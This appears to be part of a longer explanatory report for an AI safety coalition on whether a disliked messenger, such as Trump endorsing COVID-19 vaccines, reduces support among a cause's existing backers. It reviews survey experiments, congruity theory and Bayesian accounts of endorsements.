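# Can Advocating a Risk Through an Unwelcome Messenger Weaken Support Among Allies?

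## What it means to lose supporters through the wrong messenger

At the US vice-presidential debate on 7 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the country, the moderator asked whether people should take one if the Trump administration approved it. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, said she would be first in line if doctors recommended it, but if Donald Trump recommended it, "I'm not taking it" (Commission on Presidential Debates, *October 07, 2020 Vice Presidential Debate Transcript*, 2020). She was objecting to Trump's recommendation, not to vaccination itself, and she did consider the virus dangerous, having criticized the administration earlier in the evening over 210,000 deaths.

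A candidate's remark four weeks before an election tells us little about voters, but Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) found in *Endorsements vs. information* that in the same month, Trump's endorsement did lower Americans' average willingness to take a vaccine. Campaigns about other dangers face the same difficulty when they seek new supporters, because the people they have not reached often trust a figure whom their current supporters cannot stand. If that figure takes up the warning, some new people may listen, but existing supporters may believe the warning less, back the remedy less, or leave.

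The question matters in practice to an AI safety coalition, the organisations and public figures who cooperate to reduce severe risks from advanced AI despite their other disagreements. In September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon were both on the programme of a Washington assembly on curbing AI, as NPR reported in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026).

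### Messengers, channels and cues

A messenger is the person, organisation or institution from which an audience hears a claim. The channel is the whole route by which the claim arrives, made up of the messenger, outlet, funder and framing. Framing is the aspect of the issue that a message puts first, such as security, jobs or health. A supporter is a member of the public who already believes in the risk or backs action on it. An ally is an organisation or public figure already working with the campaign. A new constituency is a group that the campaign hopes to win over.

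Supporters may object to any part of a channel:

- a politician, whose other positions they oppose;
- an institution, such as a government agency, church or scientific journal, that they regard as partisan or untrustworthy;
- a funder, for example a company that would profit from the remedy;
- a framing, as when a campaign that began with human rights starts to talk about national strength;
- a partner organisation, whose name appears beside the campaign's on a letter or a platform.

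A cue is information about who backs a claim or policy, not about the reasons for it. "The president recommends this vaccine" is a cue, while "the vaccine prevented most severe cases in a trial" is a reason. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock makes this distinction between "group cues", which are messages about which groups take which side, and "persuasive information", which is facts and arguments aimed at moving an attitude in a given direction. He concedes that the two can be hard to separate because many real messages contain both. A speech by an unwelcome politician nearly always does, since the audience hears the argument and also learns who is making it.

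### Belief, policy support and cooperation

Suppose a residents' group campaigns to replace lead water pipes. Of its 100 members, 90 believe the water is dangerous, 80 back a new local tax to pay for the work, and 40 are willing to knock on doors. A property developer whom most of them dislike then offers to front the campaign, and the group accepts. A month later, 90 members still believe the water is dangerous and 79 still back the tax, but only 22 are willing to knock on doors. The group has lost nearly half its volunteers, and a survey of members' beliefs about lead would not have detected the loss.

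The drop could have appeared in a different measure. If members suspected that the developer's own firm would win the contract, they might turn against this particular tax but still believe in the danger and volunteer for the group. If the developer had paid for the laboratory tests, members might begin to doubt the lead readings. So the wrong messenger can weaken belief that the risk is real, support for a given policy, or willingness to work with the campaign, and each needs to be measured separately.

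Researchers have found cases in which evidence changed people's beliefs about a policy's effects without detectably changing their support for it. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) gave people invented research reports on capital punishment, then asked whether the death penalty reduces crime and whether they favoured it. Among opponents of the penalty, each additional report of a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. It raised support for the penalty by 0.07 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

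Climate policy is a closer case, because the proposer's name itself can reduce support for a policy. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) reports surveys of about a thousand Americans in 2014 and again in 2016. It used a lenient measure of belief in climate change, counting anyone whose average response to four statements about warming fell on the agreeing side of neutral. By that measure, 70 per cent of Republicans believed in climate change in the first survey and 63 per cent in the second. Yet members of both parties rated climate policies lower when the other party proposed them. Someone who believes in the risk may therefore reject a remedy because of who proposed it.

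Willingness to work with a campaign is the least studied of the three. The nearest evidence concerns sharing messages online. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which Monica Gamez-Djokic and colleagues wrote messages for causes such as abortion rights in two moral vocabularies, one of rights and harm to individuals, the other of sanctity, family and social order. Liberals were less willing to share the version that sounded conservative. Gamez-Djokic told Dolan that this did not necessarily mean they disagreed with the cause; they seemed reluctant to spread language they associated with their opponents. Conservatives were about equally willing to share either version of messages for conservative causes. The participants came from online convenience samples and mostly reported what they would do rather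 than what they had done, and sharing a message takes much less effort than giving up weekends to a campaign. The experiments therefore only suggest that people can step back from a campaign without changing their minds.

### Persuasion, no effect and backlash

A message persuades when it moves opinion towards what it recommends, and causes backlash when it moves opinion away. It has no effect when opinion stays where it would have been anyway. Campaigners often use "backlash" for any hostile reception, which causes confusion because an audience can boo a speaker and still come away slightly more convinced. Coppock argues that several well-known theories of public opinion also mistake people's dislike of a message or messenger for proof that the message failed. Angry letters from supporters are therefore good evidence that they dislike the new messenger, and perhaps a warning that some will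 leave, but poor evidence that they have stopped believing in the risk.

Guess and Coppock looked for backlash in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment. They grouped people by their prior opinions, showed them evidence or arguments for one side or the other, and estimated the effect within each group. Of the 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later list of eight corrections to the published article, does not overturn that finding.

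Backlash against evidence is rare, which is reassuring about arguments but much less so about messengers. Guess and Coppock distinguish their result from research on party cues, where the same cue can move the two parties in opposite directions. A coalition therefore cannot infer from their result that its supporters will keep supporting it when the messenger is someone they detest.

In the gun control experiment, 93 per cent of the people who already favoured stricter laws and saw no evidence said again that they favoured them. Evidence for stricter laws raised that figure by about one point, while evidence against them lowered it by about eight. Support among people who already agree can fall much further than it can rise, so a campaign should expect only small gains among its own supporters, whoever delivers the message.

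### Opponents who were never won

A campaign shrinks when it loses somebody who used to vote, give or volunteer, whereas failing to win a new supporter means it misses a gain. Robert Inglis, a Republican who represented South Carolina in Congress, is an example of the second. He has recalled that for his first six years there he dismissed climate change without looking into the science. All he knew, he said, was that Al Gore was for it. Van Boven and colleagues quote the remark, and people sometimes cite cases like it to show that the wrong messenger reduces support for a cause. Inglis was not yet a supporter, though, so Gore failed to win him and may have made him harder to win. Inglis later changed his mind, after members of his family had pressed him, and proposed a carbon tax.

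Studies that report "polarisation" often leave open which group moved, because the word usually describes a difference between groups. The figures below are invented, and give the share of a policy's past backers and past opponents who support it. The two groups are equal in size.

| | Past backers | Past opponents | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new messenger | 90% | 30% | 60 | 60% |
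| Opponents harden | 90% | 20% | 70 | 55% |
| Backers leave, opponents come over | 75% | 45% | 30 | 60% |

In the middle row the gap widens, so a researcher would report polarisation even though the campaign has lost no supporters. In the bottom row the gap halves and the average stays the same, but the campaign loses a sixth of its supporters. Anyone looking only for polarisation would see this as good news. If an unwelcome messenger has any effect, it is likely to resemble the bottom row, because the messenger is disliked by the campaign's own supporters and admired by the other side.

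Published studies use "polarize" for quite different patterns. In *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, Zhang tested how the endorsement of Joe Biden for president by *Nature*'s editors affected trust in the journal. Of 4,260 American adults, some read about the endorsement and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. The endorsement lowered trust among Trump's supporters and barely changed it among Biden's, and Zhang concluded that such endorsements can "undermine and polarize" confidence. Baxter-King and colleagues use the same word for the effect of Trump's vaccine endorsement, which lowered vaccination intentions among Democrats and raised them among strong Republicans.

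Neither pattern alone shows how many supporters a cause lost, because a voter's party is only a rough guide to what that voter previously thought of a journal or a vaccine. Some of the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment presumably trusted *Nature* beforehand, and the journal lost support when their trust fell, but others had never trusted it. To count lost supporters, a researcher has to ask people what they think before they hear from the messenger, as Guess and Coppock did, and then report the result for only those who already supported the cause.

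### How a survey experiment measures the effect

Most of the evidence on messengers comes from randomised survey experiments. Researchers write two or more versions of a questionnaire that differ in one respect, randomly assign people to a version, and compare the answers. People whose version includes the message are the treatment group, and the rest are the control group.

Random assignment matters because people choose whom they listen to. If the residents' group compared members who attended the developer's rally with members who stayed away, any difference in their answers would mostly reflect what kind of person goes to rallies. Assigning members at random makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the message.

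In a June 2021 experiment, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 30,857 people which of three mask policies they preferred. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, was then advising that unvaccinated people wear masks indoors and that vaccinated people need not. The control group saw the three options plainly worded, while the treatment group saw the words "Following CDC recommendations" before the option that matched the agency's advice. Those words raised the share choosing that option by 6 percentage points, from 23.7 per cent to nearly 30 per cent.

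That difference is the treatment effect, measured in percentage points, which are found by subtracting one percentage from another. A rise of 6 points from 23.7% is therefore an increase of about a quarter in the original share. Chance differences between the groups give each estimate a margin of error, here roughly 1.4 points either way, so the data are consistent with a true effect of about 4.6 to 7.4 points. The effect was similar across parties.

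The logic has a limit, which Guess and Coppock set out formally. For any one person the effect of a message is the difference between two opinions, the one that person would hold after seeing it and the one the same person would hold without it:

effect on person *i* = Yᵢ(message) − Yᵢ(no message)

Backlash occurs when a message in favour of something leaves a person less supportive of it than they would have been without the message. Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without the message, so they can only estimate averages over groups. If the message lowers average support among supporters, at least some of them must have become less supportive. If the average holds steady, some may still have become less supportive while others became more so.

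Coppock reports an experiment in which some people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, while a control group read nothing. In an online sample, Democrats who read it moved about half a point towards the flat tax on a seven-point scale, and Republicans moved about twice as far. This is evidence that a politician from the other party can persuade. It doesn't show whether Paul's name made the article less persuasive, because nobody read the same article under another name. A comparison with reading nothing is useful to a coalition that would otherwise stay silent, but a coalition that could send somebody else needs an experiment that tests the same words from two messengers.

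Effects in this literature are usually modest. Coppock puts the typical change from an article, a video or a summary of research at around five percentage points, of which a third to a half remains ten days later. Those figures are for arguments heard once and may not hold for a cue that the news repeats for months. Surveys of the public also can't detect an allied organisation quietly withdrawing its name from a campaign, so evidence about allies has to come mainly from the history of actual campaigns.

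### The order of the decision

A coalition considering an unwelcome messenger does best to start by working out what its supporters would object to and why the objection might spread from the messenger to the belief. It can then look at the record of earlier campaigns on vaccines, climate change and nuclear disarmament. Next, it can identify the different groups among its supporters and allies, since a messenger who repels one group may not matter to another, and test the messenger on a sample of them before going public. After that, it can weigh the likely losses against the likely gains in the new constituency. The last step is to choose a form of cooperation, because sharing a stage, signing a joint letter and working separately for the same bill expose supporters to the messenger to very different degrees. Someone judging a decision already made can take the same steps, but will often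 lack a survey of supporters from before the event.

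## Working out why a disliked source might lower a belief

Suppose a member of the residents' group wants the lead pipes replaced but strongly dislikes the property developer who now fronts the campaign. The developer's involvement doesn't change the water, but it may make the member less sure that the pipes are dangerous, or less keen to replace them. Researchers have proposed four explanations. The member's dislike of the developer may spread to the cause. The member may treat the endorsement as evidence and reason from it. The developer may bring a remedy that the member rejects. Or the member may take the endorsement as a sign that their own side thinks differently. A coalition needs to know which explanation applies, because each one means that different supporters are at risk and that keeping them requires a different approach.

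### Dislike that spreads to the cause

Charles Osgood and Percy Tannenbaum proposed congruity theory in 1955, arguing that people prefer simple judgements in which good sources favour good things and bad sources favour bad ones. Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) reprinted much of their article, including its Cold War examples. Most Americans would have found it natural for President Eisenhower to defend freedom of the press, and jarring for the *Daily Worker*, a communist newspaper, to do the same.

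According to the theory, people can hold clashing attitudes for years without discomfort until a message links them. Osgood and Tannenbaum thought that a news photograph of two people shaking hands, or the two simply appearing together, could have the same effect as an explicit endorsement. A coalition that puts a disliked politician on its platform has therefore made such a link, whatever its speakers say.

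Osgood and Tannenbaum had people rate sources and topics on the same seven-step scale, from −3 (very unfavourable) through 0 to +3 (very favourable). When a source rated S speaks in favour of a cause rated C, the predicted changes are:

change in the cause's rating = |S| ÷ (|S| + |C|) × (S − C)

change in the source's rating = |C| ÷ (|S| + |C|) × (C − S)

The vertical bars mean "ignore the sign". The last bracket in each line is how far one rating would have to move to match the other, and the fraction divides the movement so that the more extreme rating moves less. If a supporter rates the cause +2 and the endorser −1, the cause changes by 1/3 × (−3) = −1 and the endorser by 2/3 × 3 = +2, so both finish at +1.

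Osgood and Tannenbaum then allowed for incredulity, since someone who reads that Eisenhower favours communism will probably not believe the report. Their correction shrinks both movements by (S² + 1) × (C² + |C|) ÷ 40. In this example it comes to 0.3, so the cause ends at +1.3 and the endorser at +0.7. They picked the constants without a theoretical reason and left later experiments to settle the exact form. Applying the corrected formula to other listeners gives these falls in the cause's rating:

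| Listener's rating of the cause | Endorser rated −1 | Endorser rated −2 | Endorser rated −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| +1 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| +2 | 0.70 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| +3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On these figures, a campaign loses most among the undecided and the lukewarm. Committed supporters barely move, but only because they doubt that the endorsement happened, which is hard to doubt when the politician turns up at the press conference. Without the correction for doubt, a supporter's rating of the cause falls by the strength of their dislike for the endorser, however committed they are. It drops one point for an endorser rated −1 and three points for one rated −3.

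Falls of that size look too large. When Coppock and his collaborators gave Rand Paul's flat-tax article to a sample of policy professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.29. The formula predicts that a mildly disliked endorser's name alone would move a supporter by 0.7 to 1 point. The comparison is rough because an argument and an endorsement are different treatments, but it suggests using the theory to predict the direction of a change and not its size.

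The scale also measures attitude rather than belief. People rated topics on pairs such as good–bad, fair–unfair and valuable–worthless, so a fall from +2 to +1 means they liked the cause less. A resident could like the campaign less and still believe the water is poisonous.

The formula also ignores the strength of an endorsement, so a grudging one counts the same as a passionate one. *The Effects of Assertion Intensity on the Congruity Model* (McEwen, 1967) tested whether this matters by giving 161 students mild or harsh criticisms of a topic they liked, from a source they liked. The formula predicted the change in their view of the topic better when the criticism was about as strong as their own feeling. Their view of the source showed no such pattern. McEwen did not test disliked endorsers, so the experiment can't show whether a lukewarm endorsement from one does less harm than a warm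 one.

If congruity theory is right, a campaign would distance itself from the disliked figure by keeping them out of its photographs and off its letterhead. It would also accept a mildly disliked endorser more readily than a detested one.

### The endorsement as evidence

A supporter may instead ask what the endorsement reveals. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives the answer for someone who reasons consistently. Let p be the supporter's belief beforehand, T the chance that this source would back the claim if it were true, and F the chance that the source would back it if it were false. Then:

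belief afterwards = (T × p) ÷ (T × p + F × (1 − p))

Suppose a resident is 70 per cent sure the pipes are dangerous. She thinks the developer would campaign against them with probability 0.5 if they were dangerous and 0.6 if they were safe. If the developer does campaign, her belief falls to (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 66 per cent.

To arrive at those two numbers, she needs an unusual suspicion that the developer is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. If she thinks only that the developer would say anything for money, and so would raise the alarm equally often either way, her belief stays at 70 per cent. She might reason that the developer sells houses nearby and would keep quiet about a real danger, but has nothing to fear from a scare that tests will soon dispel and would win a contract in the meantime.

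Now suppose that the endorser is the water company, which would have to pay for part of the work. She thinks it would back the claim with probability 0.3 if the pipes were dangerous and 0.1 if they were safe. Her belief therefore rises to 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.03), or about 88 per cent. The company is less likely than the developer to endorse the campaign in either case, but it is three times as likely to do so if the pipes are dangerous as if they are safe. An endorsement with a probability of 0.1 in either case would also be surprising, but it would not change her belief.

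The same person can therefore strengthen one listener's belief and weaken another's. If half the residents know the developer only as a bidder for the contract, and the other half know that the developer owns a street of old houses whose value will collapse, they will draw opposite conclusions from the same speech. The effect also depends on timing, because once everyone knows where a politician stands, another speech saying the same thing gives listeners almost no new information.

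Distrust usually makes people ignore a source. Coppock illustrates this with a climate sceptic who gives climate change a 1 per cent chance of being real and thinks scientists would report warming with probability 0.99 if it were real and 0.98 if it were not. A new report of warming still raises the sceptic's belief, but only to 1.01 per cent.

Coppock's main complaint about the Bayesian account is that it can fit any result, because a researcher can always find values of T and F that explain whether belief rose or fell, and by how much. Theorists can rule out a fall by assuming that nobody thinks a message more likely when it is false. That assumption is reasonable for a scientific report but less so for a politician who stands to gain from the message. A coalition can test the account by asking supporters for T and F before the announcement and checking whether those values predict how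 belief changes.

The supporters at risk are those who suspect the messenger has a motive to raise a false alarm, especially if they were unsure to begin with. With the developer's numbers, a resident who started out 95 per cent sure would fall only to 94. The developer can help keep the supporters at risk by publicly ruling out a bid for the contract, which weakens the motive for a false alarm and so lowers F. The campaign can also publish test results from a laboratory that nobody in the dispute pays, which would give residents better evidence than the endorsement.

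### A remedy that supporters reject

People sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) tested this in *Solution Aversion* with four studies at Duke University, three on environmental science and one on crime. In one, self-identified Republicans and Democrats read a statement on global warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and then evaluated a proposed remedy. Some saw a remedy based on carbon taxes or other regulation, while others saw one based on the free market, such as new green technology.

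According to Duke Today (2014), the university's news service, 22 per cent of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the scientific statement indicated when the remedy was regulatory, compared with 55 per cent when it was free-market. The statement was the same for both groups. Among Democrats the remedy made no difference.

The 33-point gap is more than six times what Coppock considers typical for an article or a video, so a coalition should expect a much smaller one outside the experiment. The experiment also compared two remedies with each other, so it can't show whether the tax lowered Republicans' belief in the science, which would count as a loss, or the technology raised it.

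The tendency is not confined to conservatives. In their study of crime, Campbell and Kay found the same kind of motivated scepticism among people who favoured gun control. Campbell told VICE News that the effect was "about ideology not about party membership". On that view, a carbon tax would put off a believer in free markets even if a Republican proposed it.

Campbell and Kay varied the remedy, not the messenger, so applying their result to an unwelcome endorser requires a further inference. That inference is plausible because politicians are known for the remedies they favour. A resident who wants the public water authority to replace the pipes may hear the warning about lead from a developer famous for private contracts. She can guess that the developer will propose privatising the water supply, and if she would hate that, she has a reason to hope that the lead readings are wrong.

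The supporters at risk here are those whose values clash with the messenger's usual programme, even if they have nothing against the messenger personally. A campaign can protect them by announcing its own remedy first and then asking the messenger to endorse it. It should be more careful about adopting a new remedy to please the messenger's followers, because a free-market plan that reassures one audience may weaken another's belief in the risk, as the carbon tax did among Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study.

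### What the other side's approval signals

Few voters have time to study every policy, but knowing who supports a measure gives them a quick guide to whether they would like it. If the opposing party's leader backs it, they may conclude that their own side is against it.

Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, tested the effect of leaders' names during the 2008 US presidential campaign. He asked people for their opinions on an immigration reform policy and a housing foreclosure policy. A control group read only a description of the policy. Two other groups also learned that either Barack Obama or John McCain supported it. The candidates had taken the same position on both policies, so Nicholson could truthfully use either name.

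Nicholson writes in a summary on the website of the journal that published the study (AJPS, 2014) that a candidate's endorsement did not raise support within his own party. McCain's name made Democrats more likely to oppose the policy, and Obama's name did the same to Republicans. *Polarizing Cues* also covers an experiment in which President George W. Bush's endorsement likewise repelled Democrats without persuading Republicans, and a comparison in which politicians' names divided opinion but party labels did not. These results suggest that a partisan endorser can reduce a coalition's support on one side without adding any on the other.

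The study is a limited guide to losing supporters. Nicholson measured support for two policies, and neither was a response to a warning of danger. He also grouped people by party rather than by their earlier opinion of the policy, so we can't tell from his results how many supporters were lost.

It is also unclear whether group norms explain the result. If voters were looking for their own side's position, their own candidate's endorsement should have been the best guide, but it had no effect. Perhaps they had already assumed that their candidate agreed with them, or perhaps they disliked the other candidate, as congruity theory would suggest. Coppock describes a more symmetrical pattern, in which learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Research on climate policy in Washington State tests group norms more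 directly.

The strength of such signals varies with the issue. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine similar experiments on international questions, including climate change, the rise of China and the use of military force. Each presented a widely held expert view and attributed it to experts with no stated party, Republican experts or Democratic experts. Where the public was uninformed or disagreed with experts but was not split by party, all three versions moved opinion towards the expert view, even when the experts came from the opposing party. Where the parties had already divided, people resisted the unaffiliated experts, and only messages attributed to a party's experts had an effect.

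*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2013) reports two experiments on oil drilling and immigration. When party leaders were far apart, people relied more on party endorsements and less on the substance of the arguments. An endorser who would be harmless on a new issue may therefore reduce support on an old and bitter one. A coalition that takes on a partisan messenger early also has to consider whether it is helping to divide the parties on the issue.

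Sometimes a leader changes what followers think their side believes. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, played people speeches for and against immigration by both Obama and Trump, and compared the effect with that of an actor reading the same words. The presidents moved opinion more than the actor did when the listeners belonged to their party and did not expect the message from them. This fits both the Bayesian account of surprise and the idea that followers take their side's position from its leader.

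If group norms are at work, the supporters most likely to drop the belief are those who identify strongly with the party opposed to the messenger. A campaign can best keep them by showing that their own side still agrees, most simply by having someone they trust endorse the claim at the same time. Changing the remedy would not help, because these supporters are reacting to who has endorsed the claim. To distinguish this explanation from solution aversion, researchers can look at cases where a supporter's own party proposes the unwelcome remedy. Campbell and Kay's account still predicts doubt in those cases, while a norm-based account predicts none.

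### Why arguments rarely backfire

Under all four explanations, a message can make someone less supportive, but most experiments that look for this backlash don't find it. Guess and Coppock found none in three experiments, even though they chose conditions in which theories of biased reasoning made it likely. Two of the experiments used participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and one used a nationally representative sample.

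One of the experiments revisited a study of capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who believed they had shown that the same mixed evidence drives people on opposite sides further apart. Coppock criticises the study for not randomly assigning people to the evidence and for relying on their own reports of how much they had changed. He finds a similar flaw in work by Taber and Lodge (2006), in which participants chose which arguments on gun control to read. Supporters mostly chose arguments in favour and opponents mostly chose arguments against, so the two groups would have ended up further apart even if everyone had moved in the direction of what they read. When other researchers later randomised how much unwelcome information people saw, small amounts had no clear effect and larger amounts moved people towards the information.

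Coppock calls the general pattern persuasion in parallel. Its strong form, which he accepts is false in detail, is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Its weak form is that information does not move one group towards a position and another away from it. In an example of his reported by Yale Alumni Magazine, evidence that free school lunches reduce the dropout rate can make both supporters and opponents of the policy more favourable to it, but the two groups will still disagree. He also cites work by Porter and Wood in which more than fifty factual corrections produced no backlash, though he allows that backlash has probably happened somewhere.

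Coppock does not extend the pattern to group cues. Baxter-King and colleagues found both results in one project, in which Americans split over Trump's vaccine endorsement but moved together in response to information about vaccines. The theories can explain the difference. In Bayesian terms, a listener will rarely think a sound study is more likely to appear if its conclusion is false than if it is true, but may well think this of a self-interested endorsement. In congruity theory, people have no strong dislike of an unnamed or neutral source that could spread to the claim it reports.

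When a speech carries both an argument and a disliked name, the name might stop the argument from working. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested a closely related question. They showed Americans persuasive messages alongside the opposing position of a leader of their own party, and the messages worked as well as they did without it. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis, and the result survived several further checks. The result suggests that people respond to both the argument and the leader's position, and that the two effects roughly add together.

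If the effects of an argument and its messenger also add together when a disliked politician makes the case, a message can contain a persuasive argument and still reduce support. Suppose an argument for replacing the pipes raises support by five points among undecided residents and by one point among existing supporters, nearly all of whom already agree. Suppose too that the developer's name lowers support by six points in each group. Support would end up one point lower among the undecided than if they had heard nothing, and five points lower among supporters. These numbers are invented, and Tappin and colleagues tested a trusted leader who disagreed, not a disliked one who agreed. But the example shows why support can fall most among existing supporters, because the argument can do little to offset the effect of the name when most of them already agree.

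The mix of argument and cue matters for the same reason. Readers of an article with two pages of evidence and one line naming the endorser have something to weigh against the endorser's name, but most people will see a headline saying only that a politician has joined the campaign.

In all of these experiments, a loss of support doesn't by itself show why people changed their minds. Researchers can randomly assign what people see but not a motive or a suspicion, and Coppock doubts most statistical attempts to get around that. A coalition can still test possible reasons by changing one feature of the announcement at a time. If supporters turn away from the developer but return once the developer rules out bidding for the work, they probably suspected its motive. If they return only when a trusted neighbour signs the same letter, they were probably wondering what their own side thought.

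## Estimating the loss from a disliked endorser: vaccines

The best estimates of how many supporters a disliked endorser drives away come from research on COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 and 2021, several teams described a vaccine to Americans, varied who was recommending it, and asked who would take it. Baxter-King and colleagues did the most of this work, running ten survey experiments with 85,191 respondents between October 2020 and December 2022. Two of the experiments tested endorsers, three tested official guidance or vaccination requirements, and five tested factual information. The team moved on to guidance and information because the endorsements had worked poorly.

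### Eight versions of one vaccine

In the first endorsement experiment, in October 2020, 14,946 adults imagined that a safe and effective vaccine would soon be available free of charge through a fast-track approval process. They read that it had mild side effects and would protect them for at least a year. One group of about 1,900 read nothing else. Each of the other seven groups also read that the vaccine had been endorsed by Trump, their own doctor, their pharmacy, their health insurer, a religious leader, Anthony Fauci, or Trump and Fauci together. Fauci directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and was the government's best-known scientist during the pandemic. The researchers counted anyone who answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely" as willing to take the vaccine.

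About two-thirds of the control group were willing to be vaccinated. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points, and Fauci's raised it by 5.5. *Online Appendix for Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trump's endorsement had much larger effects in some groups. The table gives the effects in percentage points for the main endorsers, along with some from a second experiment in spring 2021. It counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

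| Endorser | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2020, all adults** | | | |
| Trump | −26.6* | +10.3* | −9.2* |
| Fauci | +6.2 | +4.2 | +5.5* |
| Trump and Fauci | −10.4* | +2.9 | −3.5 |
| Religious leader | −9.5* | +1.2 | −4.7 |
| **Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults** | | | |
| Trump | −11.4* | +1.8 | −4.7 |
| Fauci | +1.8 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Biden | −0.5 | −12.7* | −9.7* |
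| Obama | −8.8 | −17.3* | −10.9* |

The estimate for each party has a margin of error of about 7 points in October and 9 to 11 points in the spring. The true drop among Democrats who read Trump's name in October could therefore be anywhere from 19 to 34 points.

Adding Fauci's name to Trump's removed most of the loss on average, and the published article concludes that it neutralised the harm. But Democrats were still 10 points less willing than if they had seen no endorser, which a campaign that checked only the average would have missed.

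Endorsers who are not politicians can also reduce support. Democrats were 9.5 points less willing to take the vaccine when an unnamed religious leader endorsed it, while an endorsement from their own doctor barely changed their willingness.

### Why the fall counts as lost supporters

Party is only a rough guide to what someone thought beforehand, but a yes-or-no answer partly avoids this problem because people who would have refused anyway cannot add to the fall in acceptance. If Trump's endorsement lowers the share of Democrats saying yes by 26.6 points, then at least 26.6 in every 100 Democrats would have accepted the vaccine without his name and refused it with it. If about two-thirds of Democrats would otherwise have accepted, as in the population as a whole, the endorsement turned away about four in ten of those who would have accepted.

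These experiments are the closest available test of the problem a coalition faces, because the endorser agreed with the people he put off and the description of the vaccine was otherwise the same.

Part of the 27-point fall may consist of small changes of mind, because someone who moved from "somewhat likely" to "somewhat unlikely" counts as a full loss. Respondents were judging an imaginary vaccine, and nobody checked whether they later got a real one. The researchers asked about party after showing the endorsement, which might have changed how a few people described themselves. They also did not publish their analysis plan in advance. These problems could change the size of the loss, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

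In a second study, *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures*, Bokemper, Huber and colleagues (2021) ran two survey experiments on nationally representative samples of voting-age Americans and sorted people by their existing views of vaccines. One experiment tested statements for and against a vaccine by Trump, Fauci and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House. Politicians' endorsements polarised the people who were already most confident in vaccines. That makes sense, since someone who would refuse any vaccine has no willingness to lose. But it is bad for a vaccination campaign, because the people it was counting on respond most to who the endorser is.

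*Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows* (Cummings, 2020), Yale's account of the research, reports that Trump's support raised confidence in the vaccine among Republicans about as much as Fauci's did. It sharply lowered confidence among Democrats and had no effect on independents. Pelosi's statements mainly affected Democrats and barely moved Republicans. Republicans had little reason to like her, so the opposing party's leaders do not always drive people away.

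In Bokemper and colleagues' experiment, willingness was 14.1 points higher when Fauci endorsed the vaccine than when Trump did, and in the October experiment it was 14.7 points higher. The figures are this close partly by chance, because the studies measured willingness differently. Cummings describes the 14.1 points as a 63 per cent increase, which implies that only about 22 per cent of people were willing after Trump's endorsement, far fewer than in the October experiment.

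The gap also combines the gain from Fauci's endorsement with the loss from Trump's. A figure like 14 fits a coalition's choice between two messengers, while 9 fits a choice between Trump and no messenger.

These endorsement experiments measured willingness to take a remedy. None measured whether Trump's name made people think the virus less dangerous, so they are better evidence about support for action than about belief in the risk.

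### Trump's power over the approval

Trump was an unusual endorser in October 2020 because he was running for re-election and headed the government that would approve the vaccine. A Democrat might reasonably have suspected that he would praise an unsafe vaccine if it arrived before the election. On the Bayesian account, that suspicion makes his endorsement evidence against the vaccine.

Bokemper and colleagues tested the suspicion more directly in a separate experiment that varied only the approval date. Cummings reports that approval one week before the election made people 4.2 points less willing to be vaccinated within three months than approval one week after it. Among Democrats the difference was 8.2 points, a fall of a quarter. Moving the date to mid-December raised overall willingness by a further 1.7 points. The speed of approval seems to have mattered less, since an expedited procedure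 reduced willingness by 3 per cent in another experiment, described in a Brookings article.

If the two studies are roughly comparable, suspicion about the timing could account for about a third of the fall among Democrats. The rest might come from dislike of Trump or from a sense that other Democrats would refuse the vaccine. Baxter-King and colleagues don't choose between these last two explanations, since both fit their results.

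Few messengers control a remedy as much as a president controls a vaccine. A senator who warns about AI and backs a bill cannot decide alone how a regulator would apply it. The October figure is therefore better treated as a bad case than a typical one. It is more relevant when the proposed messenger would run the agency that carries out the policy.

### The same test in spring 2021

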